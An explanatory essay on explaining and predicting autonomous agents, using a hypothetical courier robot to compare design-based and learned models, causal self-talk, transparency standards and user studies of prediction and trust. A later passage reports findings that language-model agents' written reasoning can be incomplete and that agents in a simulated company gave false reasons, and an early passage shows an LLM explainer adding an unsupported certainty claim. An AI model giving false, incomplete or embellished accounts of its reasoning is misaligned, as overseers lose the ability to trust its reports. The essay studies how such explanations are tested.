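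The model was prompted to give a reason in terms of the game, but it had no information about what the features meant. It rightly did not invent a story about ghosts, but it added, without support, that the agent had recognised the situation as a "high-certainty scenario". The figure behind this claim, 99.7%, is the proportion of recorded states at that point in the tree in which the network chose action 7, not a measure of how certain the network was about any of those choices.

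When the features are meaningful, a language model may add a plausible cause, as one did when explaining why a home robot failed to bring a coffee. Given the courier's tree, it might write that the robot takes liquids by the ramp because they could spill in the lift. Neither the tree nor the log contains anything about spills, but a user who reads only the English version can't tell that this reason didn't come from the tree.

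### Comparing the choice with an alternative in the user's own terms

A policy graph can compare two actions by explaining each in turn, but only if the agent has taken both in that state. It can't explain to the user why the courier robot took the ramp instead of the lift, because the log has no lift journeys with liquid parcels. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues conclude that explaining such choices requires a causal model, not just statistics about past behaviour.

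Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap*, deal with these questions by adding a simulator and letting the user teach the system her own concepts. This brings the method close to learning by questions, but it builds only as much of a model as it needs to answer one question. For the courier, it could work like this:

1. The user teaches the concept "lift-safe" by picking out examples of situations where it applies and where it doesn't. The system trains a classifier to recognise the concept in new situations. She does the same for "sealing kit present" and "daytime".
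2. She gives her foil: load, take-lift, hand-over.
3. The system runs the foil in the simulator, and take-lift fails. Suppose it is night and there is no kit. All three concepts are then absent, so any of them could be the missing precondition.
4. The system samples other situations in which take-lift works. If one of them is at night, daytime can't be a precondition. If another has no sealing kit, that candidate drops out too.
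5. The remaining candidate gives the answer: the lift plan fails because the parcel is not lift-safe.

If the foil works but costs more than the agent's plan, the system looks for concepts that explain the extra cost. The classifiers can make mistakes, so the system also calculates a confidence level for each explanation. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, and on versions of the puzzle game Sokoban. They also ran user studies on whether people found such explanations useful.

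This method has an advantage over a tree full of unnamed features, because the user already understands every term in the answer. If all the candidates are ruled out, her concepts are insufficient and she needs to teach the system another. The result still depends on which situations the system samples. If every sample in which take-lift worked was from the daytime, "daytime" would remain as a second possible reason.

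The answer explains why the alternative was worse, which may not be why the agent rejected it. The courier robot's network might have learned to avoid the lift when carrying blue containers, because most liquids in its training came in blue ones. The explanation would still be correct that the lift fails with an unsealed liquid. But it would lead the user to expect the robot to take a dry parcel in a blue container by the lift, and the robot would take it up the ramp.

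## Choosing between the agent's own design and a learned model

A building manager who has both the maker's description of the courier robot and a log of its journeys can use either one to explain what the robot does. The two explanations will often agree. When they don't, the manager has to work out which to believe, and the disagreement may reveal something that neither source shows by itself.

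No published experiment seems to have compared the two sources on the same agent with the same people. This section therefore compares how people produce each kind of explanation and how well each kind matches the agent. It does not establish which kind people learn more from.

| | The agent's own design | A learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the program, plan or design files | a simulator for questioning the agent, or a record of its behaviour |
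| Fidelity | high if the explanation comes from the parts that choose the actions, lower if it comes from a separate description | limited by the vocabulary and the situations covered, but can include behaviour that nobody intended |
| New situations | carries over if the description covers what has changed | unreliable outside the situations tested or recorded |
| Reasons or regularities | the goals, conditions and costs that the program uses | what the agent does and when; questioning can also show which facts make a difference |
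| Upkeep | someone must update any separate description when the program changes | someone must question or record the agent again when it or its surroundings change |
| Readability | good for planning agents and handwritten rules, poor for neural networks | depends on the vocabulary and on the size of the model |

Access often determines the choice, because few customers ever see the agent's program. But outsiders may also need the maker's help to learn a model. The questioning methods of Verma and colleagues require a simulator and the names of the agent's actions, which often only the maker has. Learning a model from a log may not require this help, since anyone who can watch the agent can keep one.

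"Design" also covers sources of very different quality. The courier plans from its file of actions, so that file always matches its planning, but a leaflet or a separate question-answering model can go out of date.

### When a sealing kit arrives

The log of 40 journeys came from a courier whose policy was a neural network. Suppose instead that the planning courier, whose table of actions the manager can read, had made the same 40 journeys. Someone now leaves a sealing kit at the dock, and a liquid parcel arrives. Sealing the parcel and taking the lift costs 5, against 7 for the ramp, so the manager can predict from the design that the robot will use the kit and the lift. The decision tree learned from the log tests only whether the parcel is liquid. It still predicts the ramp, because all 12 liquid parcels in the log went that way, and there was no kit at the dock for any of them.

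New records correct the tree slowly. After 12 more liquid parcels go by the lift, the log contains 12 liquid journeys by each route, and the estimate for liquids is 50%. It becomes accurate again only if somebody thinks to add "sealing kit present" to the vocabulary.

The manager also can't tell from the log that this courier plans at all. A courier with the handwritten rule "not lift-safe: take the ramp" could have made the same 40 journeys, but it would ignore the kit. To tell the two apart, the manager has to read the program or put down a kit and see what happens. A model learned by questioning would do better than the log if its vocabulary included the kit, because the software could set up that situation itself. The model would show that sealing makes the lift possible, but not that the robot prefers that plan.

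### The two dry parcels that took the ramp

The design predicts the agent's actions less accurately for dry parcels. The lift is the better route for them, so the table of actions predicts it for all 28 in the log, but two went by the ramp. The manager would not know this without the records.

The lift might have been out of order, or a sensor might have mistaken a dry parcel for a liquid one. On both trips the robot also stopped at the charger halfway up the ramp, which suggests a charging rule that isn't in the table. The log doesn't show whether this rule exists, since the robot might have taken the ramp for another reason and charged while it was there. But the manager can now check the program for a rule about the battery. If there isn't one, the next step is to send the robot out twice with a dry parcel, first with a low battery and then with a full one.

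The table of actions and the decision tree make the same prediction for each of the 40 journeys, so they are wrong about the same two. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that either is complete. A manager who kept the tree but not the log would lose the two journeys that suggest the tree is incomplete, whereas a policy graph would at least record that 7% of dry parcels took the ramp.

The manager can use each source to check the other. Comparing the design's predictions with the records reveals behaviour that the description leaves out, such as the two ramp trips. Reading the design reveals conditions that never varied in the records, such as the presence of a kit, which the manager can then test. These checks are weaker if one source has shaped the other. For example, if the manager had taken the log's vocabulary from the maker's table, neither source would have included the battery.

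### A fitted model that failed on group behaviour

The kit is an invented case, but a learned model of a real agent has failed in much the same way. In *Same physical state, different collective dynamics*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 language-model agents at points on a circle. At each step, every agent received a description of the others' relative positions and chose to advance, stay or move back. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to the language model, so in a secondary analysis the researchers tried to replace those calls with a fitted model that predicts the probability of each action.

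The researchers fitted three such models, one for each way of describing the positions to the agents. They trained the models on the language model's responses to artificial arrangements that they had designed. All three models met their criteria on artificial arrangements left out of training.

One of the fitted models then failed on arrangements that the agents had produced by interacting. In 30 of these arrangements, the language model never chose to stay, but the fitted model gave staying an average probability of 13%. The fitted model had correctly predicted staying for perfectly balanced arrangements, with equal groups on opposite sides of the circle, and it seems to have extended this prediction to arrangements that only looked similar.

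To correct the error, the researchers used one predictor for nearly balanced arrangements and another for everything else. They made no further changes before comparing this version with the original on 44 new runs of the language model, with new settings and either 9 or 17 agents. The revised model's average error was lower by 0.057 for how often the agents moved, by 0.061 for the probability of staying and by 0.013 for how closely the agents were aligned at the end, all on scales from 0 to 1. These gains are modest, and not every outcome improved.

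The researchers never ran the other two fitted models in place of the agents, because both failed a check on whether the training data covered the arrangements that interacting agents produce. In one case, the training data contained every such arrangement, but the language model's responses to them were too inconsistent to rely on. Only 5.3% of the 1,430 arrangements in the main check had adequate support.

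The same check would have helped the manager, who could have counted the journeys with a kit before using the log to predict what the courier would do with one at the dock. The count is zero, so the log contains no evidence about whether the courier would take the ramp. Ezaki and colleagues' fitted models were meant for simulation and would be hard for people to read, but the check is just as necessary for a readable tree. Good results on held-out data don't replace it if those data come from the same situations as the training data.

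### Building a readable agent or interpreting an opaque one

If the courier's policy is a neural network, its maker can also replace the network with the decision tree. The tree is then the robot's own design, so any explanation computed from it is exact.

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that researchers often confuse this project with that of understanding the original agent. The argument extends one that Zhou made in 2004 about simple rules that copy a neural network. There are two ways to measure such a copy:

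fidelity = 1 − (average difference between the copy's outputs and the network's)

accuracy = 1 − (average difference between the copy's outputs and the correct ones)

Wherever the network makes a mistake, the copy can either repeat it, which lowers accuracy, or correct it, which lowers fidelity. Zhou and Bewley both think a compromise between accuracy and fidelity makes no sense. A developer should aim for accuracy if the copy will replace the network, and for fidelity if the network will stay in use. In the second case, a copy that outperforms the network is a bad result because it hides the network's weaknesses.

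The conflict is worse for agents. There is usually no list of correct actions, so the nearest thing to accuracy is the reward the copy earns when it runs by itself. A copy that differs slightly from the agent can soon reach situations the agent never encounters, where nobody has checked the copy. Two policies can also earn the same reward in completely different ways.

Fidelity depends on which situations are used to measure it. The courier's tree agrees with the robot on 95% of all journeys and on 100% of those with liquid parcels, but on only three of the five journeys that included a stop at the charger (60%). By default, Bewley measures fidelity in the situations that the original agent encounters, though someone with a particular worry might reasonably choose others.

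In one study that Bewley cites, a tree trained to copy an agent that plays a Mario game earned about 30% less reward than the agent, and doubling the tree's size did not help. In Bewley's own earlier work on simulated driving, the largest trees matched more than 99.9% of the original's actions on unseen data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. The LunarLander copy that far outscored its original fits the same pattern. These are selected examples in a position paper, but the conflict follows from the definitions, so the examples are needed only to show that it can be large in practice.

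Bewley also advises people building a replacement not to care about fidelity for its own sake, which may go too far. Suppose the courier's network took the two dry parcels up the ramp because its battery was low. A courier controlled by the tree would never take a dry parcel up the ramp, and in a week of dry parcels its battery could run out. A long enough performance test would show this, but examining the two disagreements between the tree and the network would show it sooner.

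### Training an agent to report on itself

A developer who wants to keep an opaque network can also train it to supply a readable model of itself. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, set five requirements for any method that does this:

- It is grounded, meaning that the model uses terms people understand.
- It is flexible enough to produce models in different forms, such as labels, graphs or text.
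- It interferes as little as possible with how the agent learns and performs.
- It scales to networks of any size.
- It is faithful, meaning that the model describes the agent accurately. Ideally, people can test this by changing the model and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes with it.

Faithfulness is the hardest to achieve. Developers can already train a decoder, a program that translates a network's internal state into readable terms. A decoder might show that the courier's network represents a parcel as liquid. But that information may be in the network without affecting the route. Roy and colleagues see a similar weakness in methods that analyse only behaviour, and cite Hayes and Shah's policy graphs as an example.

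They therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A report is correlationally faithful if the agent's behaviour fits it, and causally faithful if changing the report changes the behaviour to match. For the courier robot, the causal test would be to overwrite "liquid" with "dry" and see whether it heads for the lift.

Feeding the decoder's report back into the network isn't enough to pass this test, because the network's memory already holds the same information and the network can work without the report. Roy and colleagues' method, causal self-talk, removes that redundancy during training by resetting the memory to an earlier state while keeping the current report. The agent then has to use the report to make up for the lost memory. The researchers tried three training targets: earning reward after the reset, reconstructing the lost memory, and choosing the actions the agent would have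 chosen without the reset.

The test took place in a simulated building with a duck in each of four outer rooms. Every duck had a made-up tag, such as "dax", and the agent earned a reward for touching the duck whose tag it had been told to find. The tags usually stayed the same from one trial to the next, so remembering them helped the agent. The agent's report listed a room for each tag. To test causal faithfulness, the researchers inserted a report that put the requested tag in a random room and watched where the agent went.

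With an ordinary decoder, a planted report can have no effect. When the report was fed back without the special training, the agent followed it only slightly more often than chance. With any of the three targets, the agent followed planted reports much more often. The effect was weaker when the report was a sentence instead of a set of labels, and the memory target helped little in that form.

Whenever the researchers planted a report, they also reset the agent's memory to the start of the episode, so the agent had almost nothing else to go on. The experiment shows that the agent can act on its report, but it is weaker evidence that the report guides the agent when its memory is intact. The reports covered only where the tags were, not the agent's goals or plans. The researchers also trained them on the tags' true locations, which are available in a simulator but may not be in a real building.

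### What "own design" can mean for a language-model agent

If a language model chose the courier's actions, several things could count as the courier's design. The code around the language model determines what the robot can do. If the code blocks the lift command for any unsealed liquid, that fully explains why such a parcel can't go by the lift, but it doesn't explain a choice between two permitted routes. The written instructions record what the developers want the robot to do, but the robot might not follow them. The policy is in the language model's weights, which contain no list of reasons.

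Ezaki and colleagues wrote both the code and the instructions for their agents, but their main experiment shows how little these may reveal about what agents do. The agents had no memory and no goal, and their instructions stayed the same apart from a line introducing the description of the other agents' positions. Agents running on GPT-5.4 mini aligned in all six runs at each of two settings when that description was a short numerical summary, but in none when it was a table with 24 rows. With Claude Haiku 4.5 the effect was reversed. At the stronger setting, agents aligned in none of the six runs with the summary and in all six with either of two versions of the table. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the design, because it was the same for both language models.

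Wording that should not matter also changed what the agents did. Adding irrelevant text to GPT-5.4 mini's prompt, while keeping the numbers the same, shifted its action probabilities by an average of 0.414 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Repeating the same prompt shifted them by an average of 0.069. Larger language models with a clear task may be steadier, but the result means that a true explanation of an agent's action might have to include the layout of its prompt, which few people would consider a reason.

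Mirsky and colleagues warned in 2026 that an agent's written reasoning, which looks like the missing statement of reasons, can be incomplete. Taraz and colleagues showed the same year, in a study of a simulated company, that the reasons agents give to others can also be false. Asking a different language model to explain the agent afterwards does not easily solve these problems, since the better of the two models in the 2025 memory-game test named the true cause only about half the time.

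People should therefore test written reasoning, though none of this shows that it is usually wrong. Roy and colleagues' distinction between correlational and causal evidence suggests how. Suppose the language-model courier writes "the parcel is liquid, so I will take the ramp" and then takes the ramp. This is correlational evidence that the reasoning decided the route. To get causal evidence, a tester could change "liquid" to "dry" in the reasoning, leave everything else alone, and let the agent continue. If it still takes the ramp, that sentence probably did not decide the route.

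If the agent switches to the lift, the sentence can affect its choice, but the written reasoning may leave out other influences. Ezaki and colleagues' agents returned only an action, so their experiment can't show whether the agents would have mentioned the irrelevant text. To find other influences, a tester would also have to vary the prompt's layout and wording and check whether the route changes while the stated reason stays the same. The tester would then be learning a model of the agent from outside, using the written reasoning as one more piece of evidence.

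### Which source to use, depending on who is asking

IEEE 7001-2021 is a technical standard on how much different groups of people should be able to find out about an autonomous system. The engineering association IEEE published it in March 2022, and it is free to read, according to the AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. The standard sets five levels of transparency for each group, which IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes as ranging from minimally acceptable to stringent.

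*IEEE P7001* (Winfield et al., 2021) explains the draft of the standard, which covers users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The requirements in the table come from that draft, and the published standard may differ in detail.

| Who is asking | Start with | Then check with | What the draft asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | the design | records from real use | nothing for developers themselves, who are expected to apply the standard |
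| Operator | the log for routine work, the design for planned changes | a trial run before relying on a change | nothing for operators as such, though staff who run a robot can count as users |
| User | an answer computed from the design | a simple trial of her own | a manual, an interactive simulation, and answers to "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if...?" |
| Auditor | independent records and tests | the design | evidence of testing for certifiers, logs for accident investigators, and quality and ethics assessments for lawyers |

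A developer can read the design, so the main danger is trusting it too much. To find trips like those with the two dry parcels on the ramp, the developer can check the log. If the policy is a neural network, then before fitting a readable copy the developer should decide whether the copy is meant to replace the network or explain it, because a replacement is judged by its performance and an explanation by its fidelity to the network.

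An operator usually wants to know whether the agent will keep behaving as it has. The log is good enough for that until something changes, such as a new lift or a sealing kit. The operator should then ask the maker what the design predicts, and try the change under supervision if no answer is available. The draft lists operators among the people who apply the standard, but in one of its worked examples, a hospital cleaning robot, the operators count as users and get the manual and the interactive guide.

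A user who has just seen one detour needs a short reason, and the agent's design is the best source for it if the goals and conditions are readable. Of the explanations for users in the draft, the answer to "what would you do if...?" is the hardest to provide. A learned model is also most likely to get this one wrong, since the question often concerns a situation outside the records. If the agent is a language model answering for itself, the user can test its answer by trying a dry parcel and a liquid one and comparing the routes with what it told her.

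An auditor has reason not to start with the maker's account, because the maker may benefit from making it flattering. The auditor can build an independent model from records and questioning, then use the design to help explain any mismatch. If the maker won't disclose the design, the auditor should report which situations the learned model covers, so that nobody applies it to others.

Such a model would not by itself satisfy the draft, which defines transparency as honest information from the system or its designers. For certifiers, that information starts with documents on how the maker tested the system and can extend, at higher levels, to source code and details of the training data. For accident investigators, level 2 requires a log of sensor inputs, commands and movements, level 3 adds the robot's main decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. Winfield and colleagues note that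 level 4 needs access to the robot's internal processes, so an outsider's model can't supply those reasons.

An auditor should also ask which level a product meets for each group, because a system complies under the draft if it reaches level 1 for any one group. A user manual that describes how the robot behaves could therefore be enough.

In the hospital example, the fictional maker stops at level 3 for accident investigators because the cleaning robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The courier has few behaviours too, but a level 3 log would record only that the courier had chosen the ramp for two dry parcels. A level 4 log would also include the reason, such as a low battery.

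## Testing whether people can predict the agent

An agent can meet a transparency standard even if the people around it can't predict what it will do next. The direct way to test whether an explanation has helped them is to describe a situation, ask them to predict what the agent will do, and compare their answers with what it does.

### What to ask

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares several tests of this kind. The table applies three of them to the courier robot and adds a test of what the robot can't do, which matters to anyone who gives it jobs.

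| Test | Question about the courier | Correct answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | It has loaded an unsealed liquid parcel, and there is no sealing kit. What will it do next? | take the ramp | may be easy to guess, and shows nothing if the explanation has already named the action |
| Goal | It is climbing the ramp with no parcel on board. What is it trying to do? | reach the charger | the researcher has to know the true goal, which usually means training several agents with different rewards |
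| Limits | The ramp is closed, and there is no sealing kit. Which parcels can't it deliver? | unsealed liquids | people may get it right from common sense |
| Changed situation | Someone leaves a sealing kit at the dock. What will it do with the next liquid parcel? | seal it and take the lift | an explanation that mentions the change may give away the answer |

Someone can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a porter who knows only that liquids go by the ramp would pass the first and fail the last. Gyevnar and Towers also point out that predicting single actions is a poor test of whether someone understands an agent that takes thousands of them. They suggest asking people to predict the agent's next sub-goal instead, but know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal.

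A test that asks people to predict the agent's behavior in changed situations should include both changes that affect that behavior and changes that don't. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question, a language model's answer to it, and an altered version of the question, and asked them to predict the new answer. They also had language models make these predictions, and measured how often the models just repeated the original answer. Repeating it scores well if the alterations rarely change the answer. A test on the courier could include adding a kit, which alters its route, and repainting the dock, which doesn't.

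### Why a person's own rating is a different measure

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, separates objective understanding, which researchers test with a task, from subjective understanding, which people report in a questionnaire. A questionnaire might ask whether people agree with "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves", an item from *CausalXRL* (2026). People who agree feel they can predict the agent, but they may be wrong. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a study in which participants answered the question "How well do you understand this explanation?" Someone could truthfully give the top answer and still be unable to predict the agent.

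People's accounts of their own understanding can also vary with how researchers ask. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI assistants, 73.0% of survey respondents believed they fully understood their assistant's behaviour, while almost half of interviewees described partial or no understanding. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and both figures are self-reported, so the gap doesn't measure overconfidence. But one interviewee described approving an action and then finding that the agent did something else.

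*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with a prediction test. In the study, 200 people learned to predict how a simulated AI would sort charts into two classes. Each chart had a highlighted stretch that was supposed to show what the AI based its decision on. For one group the highlighting was exactly right, and for the other three it overlapped with the true stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. People practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

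People predicted less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with fully correct highlighting, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Their ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. This correlation finding comes from an exploratory analysis of a sorting task, so it may not carry over to agents. If it does, ratings are least informative when an explanation is partly wrong, which users usually can't detect. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so predicting well doesn't show that someone knows why the AI made a decision.

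Self-rated understanding can also fail to rise when performance improves. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle by showing it sets of three tokens. Those whose feedback took account of what they had meant to teach successfully taught 10.52 of 13 concepts on average, compared with 8.88 for those without such feedback. Yet they agreed slightly less than the others that they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned (2.06 against 2.28 out of 5).

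The participants may have understood the robot better than they thought. Alternatively, the feedback may have led them to good choices without improving their understanding of the robot, in which case their modest ratings were fair. A performance test measures understanding only if people need to understand the robot to do well.

### Naming the goal of a game-playing agent

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (October 2025), Towers, Du and colleagues tested whether people can tell what an agent is trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eat dots, eat energy pills and then the ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 people saw situations from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and picked the agent's goal from the four. Everyone answered four questions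 with each of four kinds of explanation, which gives about 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | What people saw | Accuracy | Standard errors from 25% | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | +12.9 | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | +4.6 | 3.01 |
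| Optimal Action Description | a sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | +1.7 | 3.50 |
| SARFA | a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% | −1.2 | 3.23 |

The standard error measures how far a percentage would typically stray from 25% by luck if everyone guessed:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

Researchers usually take a result seriously only if it is at least about two standard errors from chance, which here means above roughly 29.3%. Only the results for the videos and the reward forecasts are that high.

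This calculation treats the 400 answers as independent, although each person gave four of them. If everyone had got all four right or all four wrong, there would effectively be only 100 answers. The standard error would then double, and accuracy with the reward forecasts would be 2.3 standard errors above chance instead of 4.6. Each person's answers were probably much less correlated than that. With the forecasts, 87 people got at least one answer right, compared with about 82 expected if the answers were independent.

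More seriously, most of the forecasts' gain came from one goal. People's accuracy was 50.5% in recognising the agent that was trying to lose a life, but averaged only about 30% for the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign of the numbers. People beat guessing for every goal only when they saw the videos, with accuracy between 40.5% for eating dots and 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts.

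Every group in the study got an explanation, but a sentence that only names the next action is close to no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers suggest using such a description as a baseline, to check that people gain something from the explanation beyond knowing what the agent did. People scored about 24 points above that baseline with the videos and about 6 points above it with the forecasts. The 6-point difference is just under two standard errors.

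The videos mainly show people more of an agent's behaviour, so their success doesn't show that people need to hear its reasons. The researchers also chose goals that would make the agents behave in visibly different ways, which is when watching works best. They tested only explanations of learned policies, so the result can't be extended to answers computed from a readable plan or goal tree.

People also rated their confidence in each answer. With the videos, confidence was some guide to accuracy. People were right in 31% of the answers they felt unconfident about and 60% of those they felt very confident about. Only five answers were in the lowest category, "very unconfident". With the sentence naming the next action, people were confident or very confident in 220 answers but got only about 28% of them right. They rated their understanding almost as highly with that sentence as with the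 videos. A designer choosing a method by these ratings of understanding would have preferred the sentence to the reward forecasts, which had the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy.

People also favored some answers over others, which an overall percentage doesn't show. When given the sentence naming the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times out of 400 (36%) but "eat energy pills and ghosts" only 59 times. Somebody who picked "survive" 36% of the time without looking at the agent would be right about 36% of the agents that were trying to survive, so the 46.5% accuracy for that goal came partly from a preference for the answer. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is acting sensibly.

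### Predicting what a team will do

Prediction is harder when several agents share the work and each sees only its own surroundings. In November 2025, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) presented explanations for such teams in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their program runs the team many times and draws a diagram of each run, showing the order of the tasks. Where the agents' records don't establish which of two tasks came first, the diagram leaves their order open. The explanations use "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for those that aren't. For example, for robots 2 and 4 to complete task C, task A must be complete and task B may need to be.

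The researchers tested the explanations on 21 people, using a search-and-rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks. Each person answered six questions with the new explanations and six with explanations made by applying Hayes and Shah's policy-graph method to each robot separately and merging the results. For some questions, people had to say when robots would do a task or what they would do next. For others, they read why the robots had failed to do a task on one map, then used that to predict what would happen on a second map.

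People answered more questions of all three types correctly with the new explanations (p≤0.01 for each). The effect sizes were between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. This may be partly because the merged explanations listed only conditions that were certain, so people asked about a possible condition would not have found it there. Every group also had an explanation, so it is unclear how much the new explanations helped and how much the merged ones misled. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that merging can leave out dependencies between robots and add irrelevant conditions. The questions with a second map do still test prediction, and they are a harder test than asking people to repeat what they have read.

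In a separate study, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with summaries of the team's most frequent plans and 3.1 with side-by-side policy graphs. They rated the summaries as more complete, but their ratings of understanding and five other qualities did not differ significantly between the two, even though the researchers had told them their scores before they rated either one.

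Some earlier studies did include people who got no explanation. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people who saw both saliency maps and bars that split the agent's rewards into parts had better mental-model scores than people who saw neither (p=0.005). The bars made a significant difference by themselves, but the evidence for the saliency maps was weaker (p=0.086). In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), saliency maps were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting a Pac-Man agent. Given these results and the 22.5% in the goal test, saliency maps are a poor first choice for helping people predict such agents.

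### How much detail operators need

An operator who can't see a vehicle depends heavily on what its software reports. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) built a chat system for people who supervise autonomous underwater vehicles. The researchers turned an expert's commentary on mission videos into a decision tree of possible reasons for each behaviour. When an operator asks, for example, why a vehicle is spiralling up, the system checks the tree against the state of the mission and reports the likely reasons, with a confidence level for each.

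The researchers compared three versions of the answers. For example, a detailed explanation was that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve its data quality, while the brief one was that it was getting a GPS fix. Seven specialists saw each version alongside three mission videos.

| Version | Mean mental-model rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | 5.86 |
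| Several detailed reasons | 5.31 |
| One detailed reason | 5.00 |

The researchers recommend giving several reasons in few words, and the brief version scored significantly higher than the others. The version with one reason was at a disadvantage because the most likely reason changed in one video as more data arrived, so the system seemed to change its explanation.

The mental-model scores are ratings of how much the explanations had increased people's understanding. Participants did not have to predict what a vehicle would do. The means appear to combine 21 ratings per version from only seven people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The participants were also experts who had earlier rated their knowledge of how such vehicles work at 6.2 out of 7, so they had little need for explanations of basics such as the purpose of a GPS fix. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues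 cite an earlier study of song recommendations in which the fullest and most detailed explanations worked best, though that study was too small for statistical tests.

A short explanation can also leave people unable to predict what the agent will do. Someone told only that the lift requires a lift-safe parcel can't predict what a sealing kit will change, though an experienced porter might work it out. To decide how short an explanation can be, a designer would have to give explanations of different lengths to different kinds of user and test what they can predict afterwards.

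### A test for the courier

The courier's maker could test a new explanation of its routes as follows.

1. **Run the robot first.** Put it in every test situation and record what it does. Score people against that record, even where the robot should have done something else. If it behaves differently from one run to the next, run it several times and ask people how often it will take each route.
2. **Hold out the test situations.** None of them should appear in the explanation or in the practice examples. The lift should be correct in about half, so that nobody can score well by always giving the same answer.
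3. **Include failures.** The robot might take an open carton of juice into the lift because the label says "books". People who assume that it always acts sensibly will get this wrong. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which describes an experiment on whether people notice that an agent has changed for the worse, cites evidence that people often assume systems improve by default.
4. **Assign people at random to three groups.** One gets the explanation, one gets none, and one gets an irrelevant text of the same length, such as an account of how the robot opens doors. All three should see the same practice trips and learn what the robot did on them. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats its no-explanation group this way, showing them the correct answer without a reason.
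5. **Ask for ratings last.** After the predictions, but before anyone learns their score, ask people how well they understand the robot and have them write down the rule they used.

The no-explanation group shows how well people can predict the agent by guessing. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people feeds of posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without telling them how the algorithm worked. People then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Their predictions were most accurate when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept in the way they would apply it themselves, and were otherwise close to chance, even for some very simple algorithms. Many people might similarly guess that a robot shouldn't take open liquids into a lift, so a correct prediction about this wouldn't by itself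 show that an explanation helped.

The group with the irrelevant text shows whether reading anything about the robot makes people more careful or more confident.

The number of people depends on the smallest gain worth finding. Let *p₁* be the expected accuracy without the explanation and *p₂* the accuracy with it. Each person answers *m* questions, and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all right or all wrong). For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

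*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] / *m*

Suppose people without an explanation get 60% right, everyone answers ten questions, and *ρ* is 0.2.

| Accuracy with the explanation | People per group |
|---|---|
| 65% | 411 |
| 70% | 99 |
| 75% | 42 |
| 80% | 22 |

To detect a rise to 75%, the maker would need 126 people, 42 in each of the three groups. Asking 20 questions instead of ten would only reduce each group to 36, and no number of questions would bring it below 30, because people differ from one another. The values of 60% and 0.2 are guesses, so the maker should run a small pilot and recalculate before recruiting everyone else.

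## Testing whether people trust the agent appropriately

Someone who can predict the courier robot's route might still trust it too little or too much when deciding whether to send it off alone. She might walk beside it on every trip although it never fails, or let it carry cartons of juice that it mistakes for books. A prediction test would not reveal either habit, so researchers also have to measure trust, and their methods sometimes give different results.

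### Trust, reliance and what the agent deserves

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) distinguishes perceived trust, which people report in a questionnaire, from demonstrated trust, which they show by relying on a machine when they could have done without it. It cites experiments in which people's ratings did not match their actions. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) similarly distinguishes an attitude from a behaviour, and suggests that mixing the two may explain why studies disagree about whether transparency raises trust.

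Neither measure shows whether the trust is appropriate, because that also depends on the agent.

| | The courier would handle the parcel correctly | The courier would get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User sends it alone | appropriate reliance | over-reliance |
| User checks the parcel first | under-reliance | appropriate caution |

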